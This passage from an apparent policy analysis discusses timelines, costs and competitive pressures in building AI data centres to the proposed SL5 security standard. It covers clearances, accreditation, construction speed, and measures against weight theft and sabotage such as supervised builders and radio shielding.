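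Cutting nine months from accreditation brings the opening forward by only two, because the hall then has to wait for the cooling firm. Tarn could open in month 21 if it hired a different firm with cleared technicians, or if its own cleared staff escorted the cooling firm's workers for the first seven months. It could also ask its sponsoring agency to sponsor the cooling firm at the start, if the agency can show that the firm needs classified access and if DCSA will process the two companies together.

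If construction instead took 42 months, as it would at Dugway's pace, everyone would have their clearances long before it finished. The hall would be ready in month 45 or 54, depending on how the official handled accreditation. A project that started in December 2026 would open in September 2030 at the earliest, after the SL5 Task Force's target. With the 18-month building, it would open by June 2029 however accreditation was handled.

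A private SL5 site needs neither the government clearances nor the accreditation, but the chips could take longer than anything in the table, and hiring more builders would not speed up their design. If suitable accelerators are not already on the way, the opening date will probably depend on when they arrive.

### Is it worth paying before the rules are final?

The most obvious objection to building early is that an owner might pay for space, shielding and special chips and never switch to SL5. The expense can still be small compared with the cost of the whole site. One per cent of the Paducah campus's planned cost is $1 billion, which may not be enough for SL5 but could pay for a lot of extra land, better walls and careful supervision. These are also the items least likely to go to waste if the standard changes.

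Researchers may worry more about delay. In a May 2025 talk (*Security*), Thiergart acknowledged that the government's usual way of dividing up secret information would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, that clearances are too slow for them, and that few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. The SL5 draft would address some of these problems by allowing protected offices in cities and freer experiments outside the weight enclaves. Nevo argues that developing the option of SL5 does not by itself slow AI progress, which is convincing while the protection stays switched off. But a company would have to switch it on just as AI was starting to speed up the company's research, when even a short delay could matter most.

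Competition makes that decision harder. A company that accepts the delay may lose its lead to rivals that don't, so Nevo doubts that companies will spend enough unless the government steps in. Thiergart suggests rewarding those that reach a given security level with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. The government could also set conditions in federal leases. The Army already makes developers guarantee 14 days of power, so it could require them to leave room for shielding or keep construction records too. Lease conditions would not bind rivals that build on private land, though, and developers may go elsewhere if the conditions are too strict.

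The most difficult objection is that the owner may prepare for the wrong attack. Shielded racks and limits on outgoing data mainly prevent theft. Thiergart argues that if Chinese models caught up with American ones, China would have less reason to steal weights and more reason to sabotage American training. Research secrets are also small enough to get past almost any limit on outgoing data.

An owner can reduce this risk by starting with measures that help against several kinds of attack. Supervising the builders makes it harder to hide a listening device or one that could damage the cooling system. Separate power and cooling routes protect against accidents as well as sabotage, and vetted technicians are useful whatever the attacker wants. Full radio shielding is more specialised, so on a private site the owner could reasonably leave room for it and wait until the SL5 Task Force decides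 how much each rack needs.
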